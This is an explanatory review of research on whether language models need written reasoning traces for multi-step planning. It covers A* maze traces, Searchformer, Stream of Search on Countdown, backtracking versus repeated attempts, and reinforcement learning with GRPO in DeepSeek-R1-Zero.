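# Explicit and Implicit Reasoning in Language Models: Are Written Derivations Needed for Multi-Step Planning?

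## What it means for a reasoning trace to be needed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. To solve a problem that takes several steps, the model can use explicit reasoning, writing out the steps before it answers. It can also use implicit reasoning, answering immediately and doing any intermediate work in the network's internal computations. The tokens between the problem and the final answer form a trace, or derivational trace. Models answer many kinds of question better when they write a trace first, but researchers disagree about why. Some hold that a model learns to plan reliably only by training on written derivations. Others hold that training on scores for its answers is enough, that the model no longer needs derivations after training, or that even derivations for a different problem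 can help.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe both kinds of reasoning as one process with two stages. For a problem $x$, a model $\pi_\theta$ first produces intermediate steps $z$ and then an answer $a$:

$$z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z).$$

Reasoning is explicit if the model writes $z$ out as text and implicit if $z$ stays in the network's internal states. Both definitions assume that there are steps. Experiments must determine whether a model that answers immediately has worked through any steps or has only matched the problem to a familiar pattern.

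### Layers, passes and written tokens

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the numbers at every position, drawing on the positions before it. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one new token. The software picks this token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

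The number of layers is a design choice and does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. *Beyond A** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used networks with 6 layers at the smallest and 9 at the largest in its maze experiments. Within a pass, a layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so the number of layers limits how many operations that depend on one another a single pass can perform.

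Writing a token gets round this. A result that emerges at the top of the stack becomes a token, and that token enters at the bottom on the next pass. A 6-layer model that writes a hundred tokens has gone through its layers a hundred times, and each time it could read everything written before. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the passes as separate and stateless, with the tokens carrying the state of the computation from one to the next. (A later pass can also draw on the internal numbers at earlier positions, but those follow from the tokens, and anyone who had the tokens could recompute them.)

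The same paper distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, meaning the tokens as an English reader understands them. A token gives the model another pass and a place to store a result, and neither function obviously requires the words to make sense to a person. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a test on arithmetic and dynamic programming, a class of problems solved by building up a table of smaller results. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces made little difference to accuracy. Packing each number into a single artificial token helped on multiplication of two five-digit numbers but hurt on dynamic programming, where the numbers to store were larger. The model could therefore do without the wording, but it still had the intermediate results in some form, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when those results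 are wrong.

### Planning and A* search

Planning here means choosing a first move whose merit depends on later ones. In the puzzle Sokoban, for example, a worker must push boxes onto docks and cannot pull them, so one careless push can leave a box stuck and the puzzle unsolvable.

Producing text token by token seems poorly suited to multi-step planning. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni, et al., 2024) points out that the usual training objective, predicting only the next token, has no explicit mechanism for looking several steps ahead or revisiting the path so far. A network might still develop an implicit one in its layers. But a model that writes the first step of a path without a trace must either have already accounted for the rest of the path somehow or have guessed.

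Conventional software plans by searching. A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path, and much of the research on traces uses it because its every step is easy to record and check. On a grid of free cells and walls, A* keeps two lists. The open list holds cells that the search has reached but not yet examined; the closed list holds those it has examined. Each cell $n$ has a cost so far, $g(n)$, which is the number of moves from the start along the best route found to date, and an estimated remaining cost, $h(n)$. The algorithm repeatedly takes the open cell with the smallest sum

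$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

moves it to the closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. If a neighbour is already there and the new route to it is shorter, the algorithm lowers its $g$. When the cell it takes is the goal, it traces the route back to the start and stops.

For mazes the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal:

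$$h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|.$$

The estimate is the number of moves the trip would take if there were no walls. Walls can only lengthen the trip, so the estimate is never too high, which is why A* returns a shortest path. When the goal comes off the open list, its $f$ is the actual length of the path. Every cell still on the list has an $f$ at least as large, so no route through those cells could be shorter.

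### A maze of nine cells

Lehnert and colleagues turned this procedure into training text for a model they named Searchformer. Their illustration is a 3×3 maze with its start at (0,2), its goal at (1,0), and walls at (1,2) and (2,0):

```
y=2    S   #   .
y=1    .   .   .
y=0    .   G   #
      x=0 x=1 x=2
```

The model receives the maze as a list of tokens:

```
start 0 2
goal  1 0
wall  1 2
wall  2 0
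```

The left-hand column below is the trace, and the right-hand column explains it. A "create" line records a cell joining the open list, and a "close" line records its move to the closed list. The first two numbers are the cell's coordinates, and the two with a "c" in front are its costs, $g$ and then $h$.

| Trace | What happens |
|---|---|
| `create 0 2 c0 c3` | The start joins the open list |
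| `close 0 2 c0 c3` | A* examines the start |
| `create 0 1 c1 c2` | The cell below the start joins the open list |
| `close 0 1 c1 c2` | A* examines that cell |
| `create 0 0 c2 c1` | The bottom-left corner joins the open list |
| `create 1 1 c2 c1` | So does the centre of the maze |
| `close 0 0 c2 c1` | A* examines the corner |
| `create 1 0 c3 c0` | The goal joins the open list |
| `close 1 0 c3 c0` | A* takes the goal and stops |

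Last comes the plan:

```
plan 0 2
plan 0 1
plan 0 0
plan 1 0
```

The start has a cost so far of $g=0$ and an estimated remaining cost of $h=3$, because the goal is one column across and two rows down. Its only free neighbour is (0,1). Closing that cell adds (0,0) and (1,1) to the open list, each with $g=2$ and $h=1$, so they tie at $f=3$. The search takes (0,0), finds the goal next to it, closes the goal and stops, leaving (1,1) on the open list. Breaking the tie the other way would have given a different trace and a different plan of the same length. Lehnert and colleagues built one dataset in which A* always breaks ties the same way and another in which it breaks them at random.

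With fixed tie-breaking, each token of the trace follows from the tokens before it by a small operation: finding a neighbour, adding one to a cost, or comparing two sums. But the trace is much longer than the plan, at 45 tokens to 12 in this example. In *Dualformer*, a follow-up to Searchformer, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2025) found that Searchformer traces averaged more than 1,500 tokens on 30×30 mazes. Some Sokoban traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens, and Lehnert and colleagues kept only traces of 10,000 or fewer.

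Here is the same training item with the trace removed:

```
start 0 2
goal  1 0
wall  1 2
wall  2 0
plan  0 2
plan  0 1
plan  0 0
plan  1 0
```

A network trained only on items of this sort is a solution-only model. It must produce the cells of the path from the list of walls without writing out a search first. It still runs one forward pass per token, but every token is part of the path, so there are none in which to try a branch and abandon it. This hardly matters in a nine-cell maze where both branches lead to the goal, but in a 30×30 maze a wrong turn at the first fork may become apparent only dozens of moves later.

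### How researchers train and test such models

Both versions of the maze item can serve in ordinary training on examples. The network reads the problem $x$ and the correct tokens so far, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the next correct token more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid y_1, \dots, y_i, x),$$

where $y$ is the sequence to reproduce. If $y$ includes the trace, this is step supervision, because every "create" and "close" line counts towards the loss. If $y$ is the plan alone, it is outcome supervision. One feature of this method matters when traces get long. During training the model always continues from a correct beginning; when it answers, it continues from whatever it has written itself, mistakes included.

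A second form of outcome supervision is reinforcement learning with a checked answer. The model writes its own trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the sequences that ended correctly more probable. A common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same problem and rewards each relative to the group's average. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model with this kind of reinforcement learning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, stress that the procedure ignored the traces' content, so a faulty derivation that happened to reach the right answer received the same reward as a sound one. A model can therefore train on many traces without anyone supplying or marking a single step.

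Step supervision needs written steps to compare with a reference, so it suits explicit reasoning. Li and colleagues note that when the steps stay inside the network, training can shape them only indirectly.

Test scores also need careful interpretation. Lehnert and colleagues often used a best-of-n test with n = 64, in which the model makes 64 attempts at a problem and solves it if a checker accepts any of them. An attempt passed if its plan was a shortest path, regardless of its trace. This test is generous because a model that finds a shortest path through a maze in only 5% of its attempts has a $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%, chance of at least one success in 64. A high score therefore shows that the model can find a good plan, but not that it does so reliably. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted any legal path that reached the goal, shortest or not, so their percentages measure something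 different from those of Lehnert and colleagues.

Out-of-distribution tests use problems of a kind or difficulty absent from training. Valmeekam and colleagues tested both. They trained models on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which never contain loops, and tested them on cave-like grids carved by a random walk, which are full of loops and open chambers. In a separate experiment, they trained models on problems whose A* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested them on problems that needed up to 4,500. A* works on any grid, so a model that has learned it should handle the caves and the longer searches, while a model that has learned the regularities of one family of mazes may not.

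### Four claims that often run together

"Models need reasoning traces" can mean any of these:

1. A model must train on traces.
2. A model must write a trace when it answers.
3. The content of the trace must be correct for the problem it accompanies.
4. Traces are what make a model reliable on harder or unfamiliar problems, even if it can manage familiar ones without them.

Comparing a model that uses traces with a solution-only model cannot separate the effect of training on traces from the effect of writing them at test time, because the solution-only model does neither. Su and colleagues separate the two with Dualformer, a model trained on traces with parts, and sometimes the whole trace, randomly removed. At test time, one extra token at the start of the answer determines whether the same network begins with a trace or goes straight to the plan.

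A trace's correctness has to be tested separately, which is possible when the trace is formal. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that replays a trace line by line and rejects it at the first illegal step. In the nine-cell maze, "create 1 2 c1 c2" would fail because (1,2) is a wall, and "close 2 1 c3 c2" would fail because (2,1) never joined the open list. A trace can fail this test even when the plan that follows it is valid. Nobody has a comparable checker for long traces in ordinary English, which is one reason so much of this research uses mazes.

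"Must" can also mean either that no amount of training could replace traces, or only that training without them takes more examples. Lehnert and colleagues found that traces helped greatly when training data were scarce, but with enough data their solution-only models matched the weakest of the models that wrote traces. At least on mazes of that size, traces were needed partly because training data were limited.

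The four main views in the dispute combine these claims differently. Researchers who think models must be shown the search, including Lehnert and colleagues, hold that a model should both train on traces and write them. They assume the training traces are correct and rely heavily on results from harder problems. Those who think checking answers is enough deny that anyone has to supply traces for training, though their models generally still write their own. A third group holds that a model needs traces for training but not for answering, and counts Dualformer's direct mode among its evidence. Valmeekam and colleagues deny that a trace's content has to be correct and that correct content is what lets a model solve unfamiliar problems, but the models in their experiments still train on traces and write them.

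## The view that models must be shown the search

Published proofs and worked textbook answers show the route that succeeded, but they usually leave out the failed routes and the point at which the author noticed a mistake and turned back. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained on such text doesn't learn to explore or to recover from mistakes, because the text rarely contains examples of either. They propose step supervision with search traces that include dead ends.

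They connect this gap in the data to two common criticisms of token-by-token generation. The first is that errors compound. If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each step and can't recover from errors, it gets through 100 steps correctly only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). The second is that the model must commit to a first step before it has written out any of the consequences. Backtracking would ease both problems, because the model could use some extra tokens to correct an error that would otherwise ruin the answer, and could follow a branch to its end before settling on it.

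Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, make the same case about mathematics. For a question $q$, a textbook prints solution steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an answer $a$. They hold that on hard problems the real process was

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a),$$

where the $z$ terms are the exploratory thoughts that the author left out. School algebra has few such thoughts, since the printed steps are more or less how anyone would find the answer. A model can learn that kind of solution by imitation.

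Their counterexample is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Given a finite set of points, no three of them on a line, a line through one point rotates clockwise until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. The problem is to show that the starting point and line can be chosen so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely often. The solution starts with a line that splits the points roughly in half. The line preserves this split as it turns, so whenever it is parallel to a halving line through another point, the two lines must coincide. The windmill therefore reaches every point. The proof takes a few sentences and uses no advanced theory, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools such as convex hulls, without success. The choice of starting line looks arbitrary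 to anyone who doesn't already know how the proof ends, and although the solution is widely available online, there is little discussion there of why the usual approaches fail.

Xiang and colleagues take their evidence about large models from a benchmark of competition mathematics. Most models wrote solutions about as long as the human ones, which is what we would expect if they were imitating finished solutions. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did better, and its lead over most of the others grew as the problems got harder. These results fit the argument, but they don't show whether a model has to see searches to learn to search, because o1 might have learned to do so from rewards for correct answers. Researchers can control what a model has seen much better by training small models from scratch.

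### Mazes with and without the search

Lehnert and colleagues trained maze models with 15 million, 46 million and 175 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Some were solution-only models, and the others, which they called search-augmented, also trained on the A* traces. The smallest training sets had 50,000 examples.

In one experiment, A* always broke ties the same way, and a model had to reproduce its output exactly. The search-augmented models did so on more than 90% of test mazes, even though the traces ran to thousands of tokens. Getting 1,000 tokens in a row right 90% of the time requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 per token, so compounding errors were hardly a problem in this setting. This is less surprising because each token of an A* trace requires little work.

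A maze can have several shortest paths, and the exact-match test gave solution-only models no credit for finding a different one from A*, a penalty unrelated to planning. A second experiment broke ties at random and accepted any shortest path found in 64 attempts. The pattern was similar. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the solution-only models fell well behind, and even the 15-million-parameter search-augmented model beat much larger solution-only ones. Adding parameters to the solution-only models barely helped when data were scarce, but more training data did help and narrowed the gap.

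The solution-only models also lost accuracy quickly as the mazes got larger, while even the smallest search-augmented model stayed fairly accurate. Lehnert and colleagues attribute this to the trace, which lets a model do more computation on a harder maze. A solution-only model has to learn direct associations between wall layouts and paths, and many of those associations will be coincidences in the training set.

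### Searchformer and search dynamics bootstrapping

Imitating A* would be of limited interest if the result were only a slower A*. Lehnert and colleagues therefore used the imitation as a starting point for a procedure they call search dynamics bootstrapping, which they applied to Sokoban:

1. Train a search-augmented model on traces from an A* that breaks ties at random and examines neighbours in random order. The model learns that one puzzle can have many acceptable traces, some shorter than others.
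2. Sample 32 sequences from this model for every training puzzle.
3. Take the shortest sampled sequence that ends in an optimal plan. If it is also shorter than the puzzle's original training sequence, use it as the replacement. Otherwise keep the original.
4. Train the model for another 10,000 steps on the revised dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

Step 4 produces the Searchformer models. Step 3 does not check that the shortened trace is still a legal run of A*. The filter depends only on the plan and the trace's length, so this stage is closer to outcome supervision, applied to a model that has already learned to search by imitation.

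The puzzles had two boxes and two docks on a 7×7 grid. The table shows the share of 200 unseen puzzles for which each model found an optimal plan at least once in 64 attempts.

| Model | Parameters | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| Search-augmented | 45 million | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, one round | 45 million | 93.5% |
| Searchformer, three rounds | 45 million | 93.7% |
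| Solution-only | 175 million | 90.0% |
| Search-augmented | 175 million | 93.2% |
| Solution-only | about 750 million | 92.2% |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came in the first round. The later rounds mainly shortened the search. On puzzles that the final model solved optimally, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. This implementation of A* estimated how far each state was from a solution by adding up the distances from the boxes to their nearest docks. A better estimate might have shortened the A* searches as well.

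The differences between models are small. On 200 puzzles, a gap of four percentage points is only eight puzzles, and the final Searchformer leads the largest solution-only model by about three puzzles, well within the reported errors. Counting any working plan, optimal or not, the 175-million-parameter solution-only model solved 95.7% of the puzzles and its search-augmented counterpart 95.2%. In Sokoban, traces mainly reduced the model size needed, since a 45-million-parameter model matched one more than sixteen times as large.

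### Stream of Search and the game of Countdown

Gandhi and colleagues found a much wider gap on a different task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, so there are up to 24 first moves. There are then up to 12 second moves and 4 third moves, for a total of up to 1,152 sequences.

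Suppose the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22, and the target is 16. A search with one dead end might go like this, in a condensed version of the notation that Gandhi and colleagues used:

```
target 16, numbers 96 11 78 22
try  96 - 78 = 18    leaves 11 22 18    (node A)
move to A
try  22 - 11 = 11    leaves 18 11       (node B)
move to B
try  18 - 11 = 7     7 is not 16, no solution
back to A
try  22 / 11 = 2     leaves 18 2        (node C)
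move to C
try  18 - 2 = 16     goal reached
```

A solution-only model would train on the successful moves and nothing else:

```
96 - 78 = 18
22 / 11 = 2
18 - 2 = 16
```

The short version doesn't show that subtracting 11 from 22 was reasonable to try, or how to find out that it fails.

Gandhi and colleagues wanted one notation that could record many kinds of search. They listed the basic operations, including expanding a state into its possible successors, choosing which state to explore next, pruning unpromising states, backtracking, and checking a state against the goal. Their traces record the current state, the goal, the choices of what to explore, the backtracking and the goal checks. The traces omit the pruning rule and the heuristic, which is the estimate of how far a state is from the goal, so the model has to infer both from the course of the search. They hoped the model would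 form its own internal versions of these, which later training could improve.

The example contains both omissions. At node B, the search doesn't bother to write that $18 + 11 = 29$ or that $18 \times 11 = 198$. And one of the two heuristics in the study, the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers, would have favoured node C from the start:

$$|16 - (18 + 11)| = 13, \qquad |16 - (18 + 2)| = 4.$$

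The other heuristic measures the distance from that sum to the nearest factor of the target. Gandhi and colleagues combined each heuristic with depth-first search, which follows one branch down before trying the next, and with breadth-first search, which advances several branches together. The breadth-first searches kept the best one to five branches, which made 12 strategies in total. These strategies solved only about 57% of 500,000 problems, and the training data included the failed searches.

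The researchers then trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch for the same number of steps. One learned from the 500,000 search traces, of which about 285,000 reached the target, and the other from 500,000 optimal paths, all correct. On new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.27% of problems, compared with 25.73% for the optimal-path model. The pattern was similar for targets that had not appeared in training. The search model did about twice as well despite having far fewer correct solutions to learn from, which is the most striking result in favour of this view.

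The model still did slightly worse than the average of the programs whose searches it had learned from, but it had a harder job. The programs use exact arithmetic, while the model has to do its own and makes about two arithmetic errors per trace. It also didn't simply copy one of the 12 strategies. On a scale where 1 means identical states, the states it visited overlapped most with those of depth-first search using the sum heuristic, at 0.57, and least with those of one of the breadth-first strategies, at 0.27.

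### Improving on the demonstrations

Like Searchformer, the Countdown model improved further when trained on its own output. Gandhi and colleagues tried two methods. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model generated traces for training problems, a program kept 100,000 that reached the target, and the researchers fine-tuned on those and repeated the process. Three rounds added about 5 percentage points. Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a second copy of the network learns to predict how well a partial trace will turn out. With a reward based on correctness and length, APA added about 6 points.

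The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of 10,000 training problems on which the original search had failed, though another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of these. They solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 strategies had solved, which is hard to explain by imitation alone. Training with APA also reduced the model's overlap with the original strategies it had learned from.

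Both methods score only the outcome, so the view that models must be shown the search is compatible with outcome supervision. Its proponents think outcome supervision needs a model that already searches, because a reward can't strengthen backtracking that the model never produces. *ASTRO* (2025) notes that open attempts to reproduce reasoning models started from large models that showed search behaviour before any reinforcement learning, which leaves it unclear how to improve models that don't. It proposes first training such models on traces with reflection and backtracking.

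Self-training of this kind has a weakness, however, which is that the model learns from traces as wasteful as its own. Moon, Park and Song, in *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, repair the traces before training on them. Take the numbers 84, 2, 14 and 15 with a target of 26. The solution is $14 + 15 = 29$, then $2 \times 29 = 58$, then $84 - 58 = 26$. Suppose the model's own search starts with other moves, such as $84 / 14 = 6$, and never finds this. The procedure has three steps:

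1. Pick at random one of the moves that the model tried from the last correct state, which at first is the starting position.
2. Replace that move with the next step of the solution, here $14 + 15 = 29$, and delete everything the model wrote after it.
3. Let the model carry on searching from there. It might now try $84 / 2 = 42$ and $29 - 2 = 27$, both of which fail.

The procedure then goes back to step 1 and replaces one of these new moves with $2 \times 29 = 58$. The finished trace reaches the target but keeps some of the model's own wrong moves. Giving the model part of the solution as a hint also produced good traces, but they are poor training material because the model would have been unlikely to write them without the hint.

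On Countdown, plain self-training raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's single-attempt accuracy from 55.3% to 62.3%, and the guided version raised it to 62.7%. Given 32 attempts, the guided model solved 96.8% of problems, compared with 77.1% for the original model and 76.6% for the plainly self-trained one. Learning from its own successes made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, and the repaired traces enabled it to solve more. The full method, which adds reinforcement learning after guided self-training, also used tokens about twice as efficiently as the methods without repaired traces. The benefit was smaller on programming problems, where a 7-billion-parameter model had to repair its own code. On one of the two benchmarks, the guided version solved 33.9% within 32 attempts and plain self-training 30.4%.

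These results support a modified form of the view. Information from outside the model's own attempts made a large difference in Countdown, but finished solutions were enough to provide it, without demonstrations of an efficient search.

### Training on failed branches

Later work focuses on recovery from errors, the part of the argument that optimal paths address least. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports pretraining models on synthetic school-level math problems whose solutions include wrong steps, each followed immediately by its correction. Accuracy rose, and the models rarely made mistakes even when the error rate in the training data was high. The paper concludes that pretraining must include such data for a model to really learn to correct errors.

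Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, train models to write an explicit backtrack action that names the step to return to. The model should return to the latest step from which a solution is still possible, because a later step would keep the mistake and an earlier one would discard good work. Training starts with correct solutions. The model then explores from partial solutions while a program checks each step, and the branches that fail become examples of when to backtrack and how far.

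Their main test was a graph in which the model sees only the moves available from its current position, so a legal move may lead to a dead end several steps later. After training on 300 problems, a model with 600 million parameters solved 76.5% of the test graphs. The same model trained on correct paths alone solved 3.8%, and it seldom backtracked. On other tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the gap was narrower:

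| Task | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The hidden graph is the most favorable case for showing models how to recover, so it is weaker evidence about planning in general. Computation inside the network cannot reveal parts of the graph that the model has not visited, so the model has to use trial and error. In a maze, a Sudoku or a Countdown problem, all the information is available at the start, and a sufficiently capable network could in principle work out the answer before writing anything. On the Sudoku and Blocksworld tasks, which also provide all the information at the start, showing models failed branches improved results by roughly 17 to 21 points.

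On Sudoku, training on the failed branches three times instead of once made the backtracking more accurate but usually reduced the share of puzzles solved. Adding a short English explanation to every move lowered the score on mixed puzzles from 82% to 58%. Beresnev and colleagues acknowledge that all their tasks have exact checkers, and that the method may not carry over to subjects where nobody can be certain which step was wrong.

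### Longer answers and matching content

These comparisons leave some doubt about why search traces help, because a model that learns from them also writes far more when it answers. In the maze and Sokoban experiments, traces made the output 10 to 100 times longer. In Countdown, the optimal-path model wrote a single path of three operations, while the search model could fill a window of 4,096 tokens. A problem counted as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the trace, so the search model could test many candidate answers in one attempt, while the optimal-path model could test only one. Some of the gap between 51% and 26% may come from those extra tries. Qin and colleagues later ran a fairer test on Countdown, letting the optimal-path model use the same amount of computation as the search model by making repeated attempts.

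The extra length is also a drawback. Lehnert and colleagues warn that traces may grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Gandhi and colleagues used only four numbers per problem because searches with five can take 60,000 tokens. If a model needs search traces mainly for the extra computation they allow, a shorter kind of text might work equally well.

Lehnert's and Gandhi's main comparisons also did not vary the traces' content while keeping their form. The failed searches in the Countdown data were still real searches of the problem they accompanied, and the A* traces for the mazes were correct throughout. The solution-only models had no trace. These two conditions cannot distinguish a model that has learned the search procedure from one that benefits from writing a long, regular sequence before its answer. Valmeekam and colleagues later added a third condition that can separate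 the two, in which the model trains on swapped traces, which are well formed but taken from a different problem.

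## The view that checking answers is enough

Xiang and colleagues object that published solutions leave out the exploration that led to them, and they want training data that includes it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero and its successor, similarly argues that answers written by people often omit reflection and checking. But it concludes that a model may do better without such demonstrations, provided that something can check its answers.

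This view takes two forms. In one, a model trains on correct solutions with no dead ends, then makes many independent attempts at each test problem, and a checker picks one that works. In the other, the model writes its own trace before answering, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the answer is correct. Both rely on checking an answer, which can be much easier than finding one. For example, checking a four-number Countdown solution takes three arithmetic operations, but finding one can take a long search.

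### One long search or many short attempts

In the original Stream of Search comparison, the model trained on search traces did better, but it could also write far more text than the other model. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches with equal computation in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for the game Countdown and 38 million for hard 9×9 Sudoku puzzles.

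For each game, a backtracking model learned from the full traces of a depth-first search. The Countdown search used the sum heuristic and abandoned a branch if the sum of the remaining numbers missed the target by more than the target's value. This search solved 57% of 500,000 problems. The Sudoku puzzles started with about 20 of their 81 cells filled in. The Sudoku search combined guessing with seven standard human techniques for ruling out digits and solved about 98% of 3 million puzzles.

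A direct model learned from the same traces with the failed branches removed, so its data had the same format and solutions. For Countdown, it trained only on the 285,000 problems that the search had solved, so it saw no more solved problems than the backtracking model did. It still wrote out every operation, because in Countdown the operations are the solution. The experiment therefore tests whether a model needs to see failed branches, not whether it can do without written steps.

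Counting tokens would not have been a fair way to equalise the computation, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones and so costs more as the text gets longer. Qin and colleagues instead estimated floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary calculations that a computer performs. For $N$ answers of $T$ tokens each from a network with $L$ layers, their estimate is

$$\text{FLOPs} = N \cdot L\left(cT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right),$$

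where $d$ is the number of values that represent a token inside the network and $c$ is the fixed cost of processing one token in one layer. By this formula, one 4,096-token search by the 17-million-parameter model costs about as much as 23 separate answers of 256 tokens, even though it contains only 16 times as many tokens as one of them.

At test time, the backtracking model wrote a single trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model made up to n independent attempts, with some randomness so that they differed. Qin and colleagues scored the direct model by best-of-n. On 200 unseen problems per game, the direct model consistently scored higher on Countdown, and the backtracking model did so on Sudoku.

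*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) reports that teaching a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to backtrack improved its performance on Countdown by about 40%. The size of that gain depends heavily on the baseline, which was greedy decoding, a single attempt that always takes the most probable next token. Much of the gain remained when the researchers did not let the model backtrack at test time.

### Why search traces held the Countdown model back

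Qin and colleagues offer two explanations for the Countdown result. One is that the backtracking model learned to imitate a mediocre search. To test this, they counted mistakes on the problems each model solved. For the search program and the backtracking model, they counted the wrong final results reached before the right one, and for the direct model, the attempts it needed. The backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the problems where the program did. The direct model needed at most ten attempts for most of the problems it solved, far fewer than the number of mistakes the program made. When the researchers fixed the number of mistakes allowed, the backtracking model solved much the same problems as the program, while the direct model solved a quite different set.

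Imitating the search program also limited accuracy. With its full 4,096 tokens, the backtracking model solved 102 of the 200 test problems, or 51%, not far below the search program's 57%. Qin and colleagues then trained models of 3 million to 144 million parameters. On Countdown, accuracy improved with size for the direct models but not for the backtracking models. On Sudoku, where the search program solved nearly every puzzle and the models were still well below it, both kinds improved with size.

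If the problem is a poor search strategy, better demonstrations should help. Qin and colleagues trained a Countdown model on a mixture of 32 depth-first and breadth-first strategies. This model did better than the original and came close to the success rate of the searches in its training data, but it didn't outperform the direct model. They found no single handwritten strategy for Countdown clearly better than depth-first search.

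The other explanation is verbosity. Training a model to write out every step of a search puts no pressure on it to do any of those steps internally. Qin and colleagues tested this by removing the last search step from the traces. In the earlier example with a target of 16, the model would have to recognise, without writing $18 - 11 = 7$, that 18 and 11 cannot make 16. The model trained on shortened traces solved 124 of the 200 problems, compared with the original's 102, and performed about as well as the direct model. It solved 41 problems that the original had missed, but failed on 19 that the original had solved. A model of this size could evidently do one step of the search internally, so making it write that step wasted computation.

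Neither explanation accounts for Sudoku, where backtracking did better. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, since a Countdown solution takes three steps and a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. Errors compound with each step. If a model that can't go back has a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each step, it gets through three steps about 73% of the time but through 55 steps only about 0.3% of the time. Even with 64 independent attempts at the 55 steps, the chance that at least one succeeds is less than a fifth.

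They tested this by changing the depth of both games. In a "stacked" Countdown, the player receives eight numbers, uses the first four to make the fifth, and the last four to make the final target. The direct model's lead shrank and at some compute budgets disappeared. In an easier Sudoku with ten more cells filled in, the backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear. The case for training on correct solutions alone is therefore strongest for short problems, which also require the least planning.

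Best-of-n also needs a checker at test time. Without one, a user with 64 candidate answers can't tell which is correct. A common substitute is majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer. Qin and colleagues found that on Countdown it did about as well as a single attempt, partly because one problem can have several correct solutions that split the vote. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that voting over 64 samples raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.3% to only 13.4%. Reinforcement learning avoids this limitation because it needs the checker only during training.

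### Reinforcement learning changes the comparison

Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models with reinforcement learning (GRPO), using the same problems as before. The backtracking model improved at every compute budget. With 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the test problems, roughly as many as the direct model had solved before GRPO. The searches that the backtracking model had learned from solved 57%. After GRPO, there was also less overlap between the problems that the model and the search program each solved with a given number of mistakes, which suggests that the model had moved away from the demonstrated strategy.

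The direct model's single-attempt accuracy rose to just over 40%, but every problem it now solved in one attempt was one it could already solve at least once in 64 attempts. Its attempts also became more alike, and further attempts added little. This is a problem for the view that checking answers is enough, because the view's two forms worked against each other. Best-of-n depends on varied attempts, but the reward concentrated the model on the few that had worked before. The backtracking model, by contrast, could still explore within a single trace.

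This fits the argument that reinforcement learning needs a model that already searches. But Qin and colleagues ran GRPO only on Countdown, with models that had been trained on nothing else. A large pretrained model starts with a much wider range of behaviors.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested outcome supervision on a far larger scale. It began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on example answers. It then applied GRPO to problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs, and the checker gave each one a reward $r_i$. The size of the training adjustment for an output depended on its advantage,

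$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose one output is correct and earns 1, and the other 15 earn 0. The correct output's advantage is about 3.9, so training makes its tokens more probable. The others each have an advantage of about −0.26, so training makes them slightly less probable. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

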